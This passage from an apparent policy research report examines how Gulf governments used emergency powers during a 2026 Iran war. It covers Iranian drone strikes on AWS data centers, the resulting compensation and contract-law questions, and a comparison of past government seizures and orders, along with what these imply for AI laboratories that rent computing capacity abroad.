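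Even so, their review of official measures between 28 February and 26 April mentions no declaration of martial law or general mobilization in the UAE, Bahrain, Kuwait, Qatar or Saudi Arabia. Nor does it mention the requisition of a private facility or an order to a data center or telecommunications operator. No other source was found that reports one. SALAM DHR, a rights group that follows Bahrain, said in its statement *Bahrain / Gulf* that it knew of no state in the conflict that had formally suspended duties under a human rights treaty, a step states often take when they declare an emergency.

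The governments found other ways to impose quite severe restrictions:

- Kuwait closed all shops from midnight to 6 a.m. on 8 April. The order came from the municipality, acting on a circular from the interior ministry, according to Arab Times' *From Midnight Tonight to 6 a.m., All Shops & Malls in Kuwait* (2026).
- Bahrain's Civil Defence Council banned outdoor gatherings on roads and in public squares, as Arab Times' *Bahrain Bans Public Gatherings Over Iranian Missile and Drone Attacks* (2026) reports. The interior ministry also banned maritime traffic between 6 p.m. and 4 a.m. (L'Orient Today's *Bahrain announces curfew for maritime traffic* (2026)).
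- Qatar evacuated residential areas near the US embassy and asked residents to leave Education City, a district that hosts American universities.
- The UAE, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain closed their airspace for various periods, which stopped private airlines from operating.

Kuwait also wrote new laws. About two weeks after the war began, it introduced prison terms of up to ten years for spreading certain information about the military, according to CPJ's *Press crackdowns in Gulf spike following Iran war, risk becoming permanent* (2026). On 15 March, the emir issued a counter-terrorism law by decree. Amnesty International's *Kuwait* (2026) criticizes the law's definition of terrorism as overly broad and vague. If a Gulf ruler can make such laws in about two weeks, a gap in the requisition statutes would protect a data center only briefly.

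Officials closed businesses, cleared districts and stopped traffic without formally declaring an emergency, so an operator waiting for a declaration would not have received one. An evacuation would remove a data center's staff, and an airspace closure would delay spare parts and replacement engineers.

### Legal consequences of the strikes on AWS

Iranian drones struck AWS's two UAE sites directly on 1 March, while debris from a nearby strike damaged the one in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting, as quoted in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026).

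Cloud companies divide a region into several "availability zones" so that customers can switch to another if one fails. The strikes impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, so the usual backup arrangements failed, according to *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes in the Middle East War* (Abuwasel, 2026). Several Emirati banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported outages.

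Bahrain had a particular interest in quick repairs. AWS publications suggest that it had moved about 85% of its government data to AWS's Bahrain region since 2019, according to DefenseScoop. We found no report that Bahrain ordered AWS to give its systems priority. Its government could requisition networks only in a declared emergency, but as a major customer it could have asked for priority.

The owner of a bombed data center has few ways to get compensation. Abuwasel considers claims against the warring states very unlikely to succeed, citing a 1923 arbitration over telegraph cables that the US Navy cut during the Spanish-American War. The British company that owned the cables received nothing because the tribunal treated the cutting as a legitimate act of war against cables that served the enemy.

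AWS would have little more success against the host governments. The US–Bahrain investment treaty requires compensation only for requisition or unnecessary destruction by Bahrain itself, so Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* (2026) concludes that Bahrain owes AWS nothing for damage Iran caused. But if Bahrain chooses to compensate local companies or other foreign investors in a similar position, it must treat AWS equally well.

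The treaty thus gives AWS more protection against Bahrain than against Bahrain's enemy. If Bahrain had requisitioned the damaged site to restore government services, it would have owed compensation for losses from the requisition, but not for the earlier damage.

AWS's customers may have stronger claims. Abuwasel cites a dispute over a charter flight that could not take place in 2015 because Saudi airspace was closed during the war in Yemen. In 2017, the Dubai courts ruled against the flight company, holding that it had promised a result and should have foreseen military disruption when it signed a contract during a war. By the same reasoning, Abuwasel expects cloud companies to have to refund customers unless their contracts expressly cover military disruption.

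That analogy is strongest for contracts signed after the war began. Customers who signed years earlier would find it harder to show that AWS should have foreseen the strikes. Many cloud contracts also apply foreign law or limit the provider's liability. We found no judgment about the 2026 strikes.

Rules that require some data to stay in the country also mattered. Abuwasel warns that customers could break them by moving data abroad in an emergency. A government could therefore rely on these rules to keep data within reach during a war, without issuing a new order.

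### What the silence can show

Probably none of the five governments publicly declared martial law or general mobilization by late April, since no declaration was reported and one would be hard to hide. In the UAE, the decree must go to the Federal National Council, and Bahrain's declaration of a "state of national safety" in March 2011 was international news. The evidence is thinner for later months. Iran's attacks continued after it signed a memorandum with the United States on 17 June, according to a joint statement that the Gulf Cooperation Council published in July (GCC 2026).

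The UAE did not openly use its widest powers even after a heavy attack, so a government will not necessarily seize private property when the law allows it.

But the governments may have had little reason to seize computing capacity in particular. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE were not yet running in March, so the UAE had no cluster of that size to seize. The war therefore did not show what a government would do if its armed forces wanted to use a very large AI cluster near an air base.

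The lack of public reports is almost no evidence about whether governments issued access orders, made informal requests or gave instructions to state-linked companies. On 6 April, for example, an Iranian drone hit a building in Fujairah that belonged to du, an Emirati telecommunications company whose largest shareholder is the federal government's investment authority. If officials wanted du to reroute traffic or share data afterward, they could have asked without issuing a public order.

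Wartime censorship further weakens the record. Qatar arrested 194 people for sharing images of the attacks or spreading misinformation, and Bahrain threatened fines and prison for similar conduct. If soldiers had occupied a server room, an engineer who revealed it might have been prosecuted.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the government did | Warning to the company | Legal obstacle | What slowed the government? | Latest known position |
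|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Suspended service and made operators send messages | Hours at most | None that the operators used | Nothing legal | Internet back after five days; fines on former leaders reportedly overturned |
| Antrix–Devas, 2011 | Cancelled a contract | None, despite months of internal discussion | The contract and two investment treaties | Nothing before the cancellation | Investors won awards and were still trying to collect in 2025 |
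| Celebi, 2025 | Revoked a security clearance | None | A claimed right to a hearing, and airport contracts | A brief court order in Mumbai | Delhi High Court upheld the revocation; Celebi appealed |
| Nexperia, 2025–26 | Took a veto over company decisions; a court then replaced its management | Little or none | A possible investment-treaty claim | China's export restrictions | Order suspended; court control continues |
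| Gulf states, 2026 | No formal emergency or requisition found | Not applicable | Not tested | Not tested | Record incomplete |

In all four completed actions, the government acted faster than the company could get a ruling. Officials needed hours or days, whereas the fastest full court ruling took 53 days and went against the company. The first award in the Devas case took more than four years. Either delay could be too long for an AI laboratory.

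Customers generally fared worse than owners. Egyptian phone users, airlines that had hired Celebi and carmakers that needed Nexperia's chips suffered losses, but none had a direct claim in the main legal proceedings. A laboratory that rents computing capacity would be in much the same position.

These cases are also a biased sample, because disputes become public when a company resists and has some way to publicize them. Vodafone answered to shareholders in London, Wingtech had to report to the Shanghai stock exchange, and Devas had investors who could afford years of litigation. Many companies comply quietly, particularly when an order is secret or they want to keep doing business in the country. Even in the highly public BlackBerry dispute, the Gulf governments and the company never published the terms of their settlement.

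The sample therefore probably overstates how often companies resist and understates how often governments use their milder powers. It may be more complete for open seizures of large facilities, which are harder to hide. A laboratory could reasonably conclude from the sample that such seizures are rare, but could not use it to estimate how often operators hand over customers' data.
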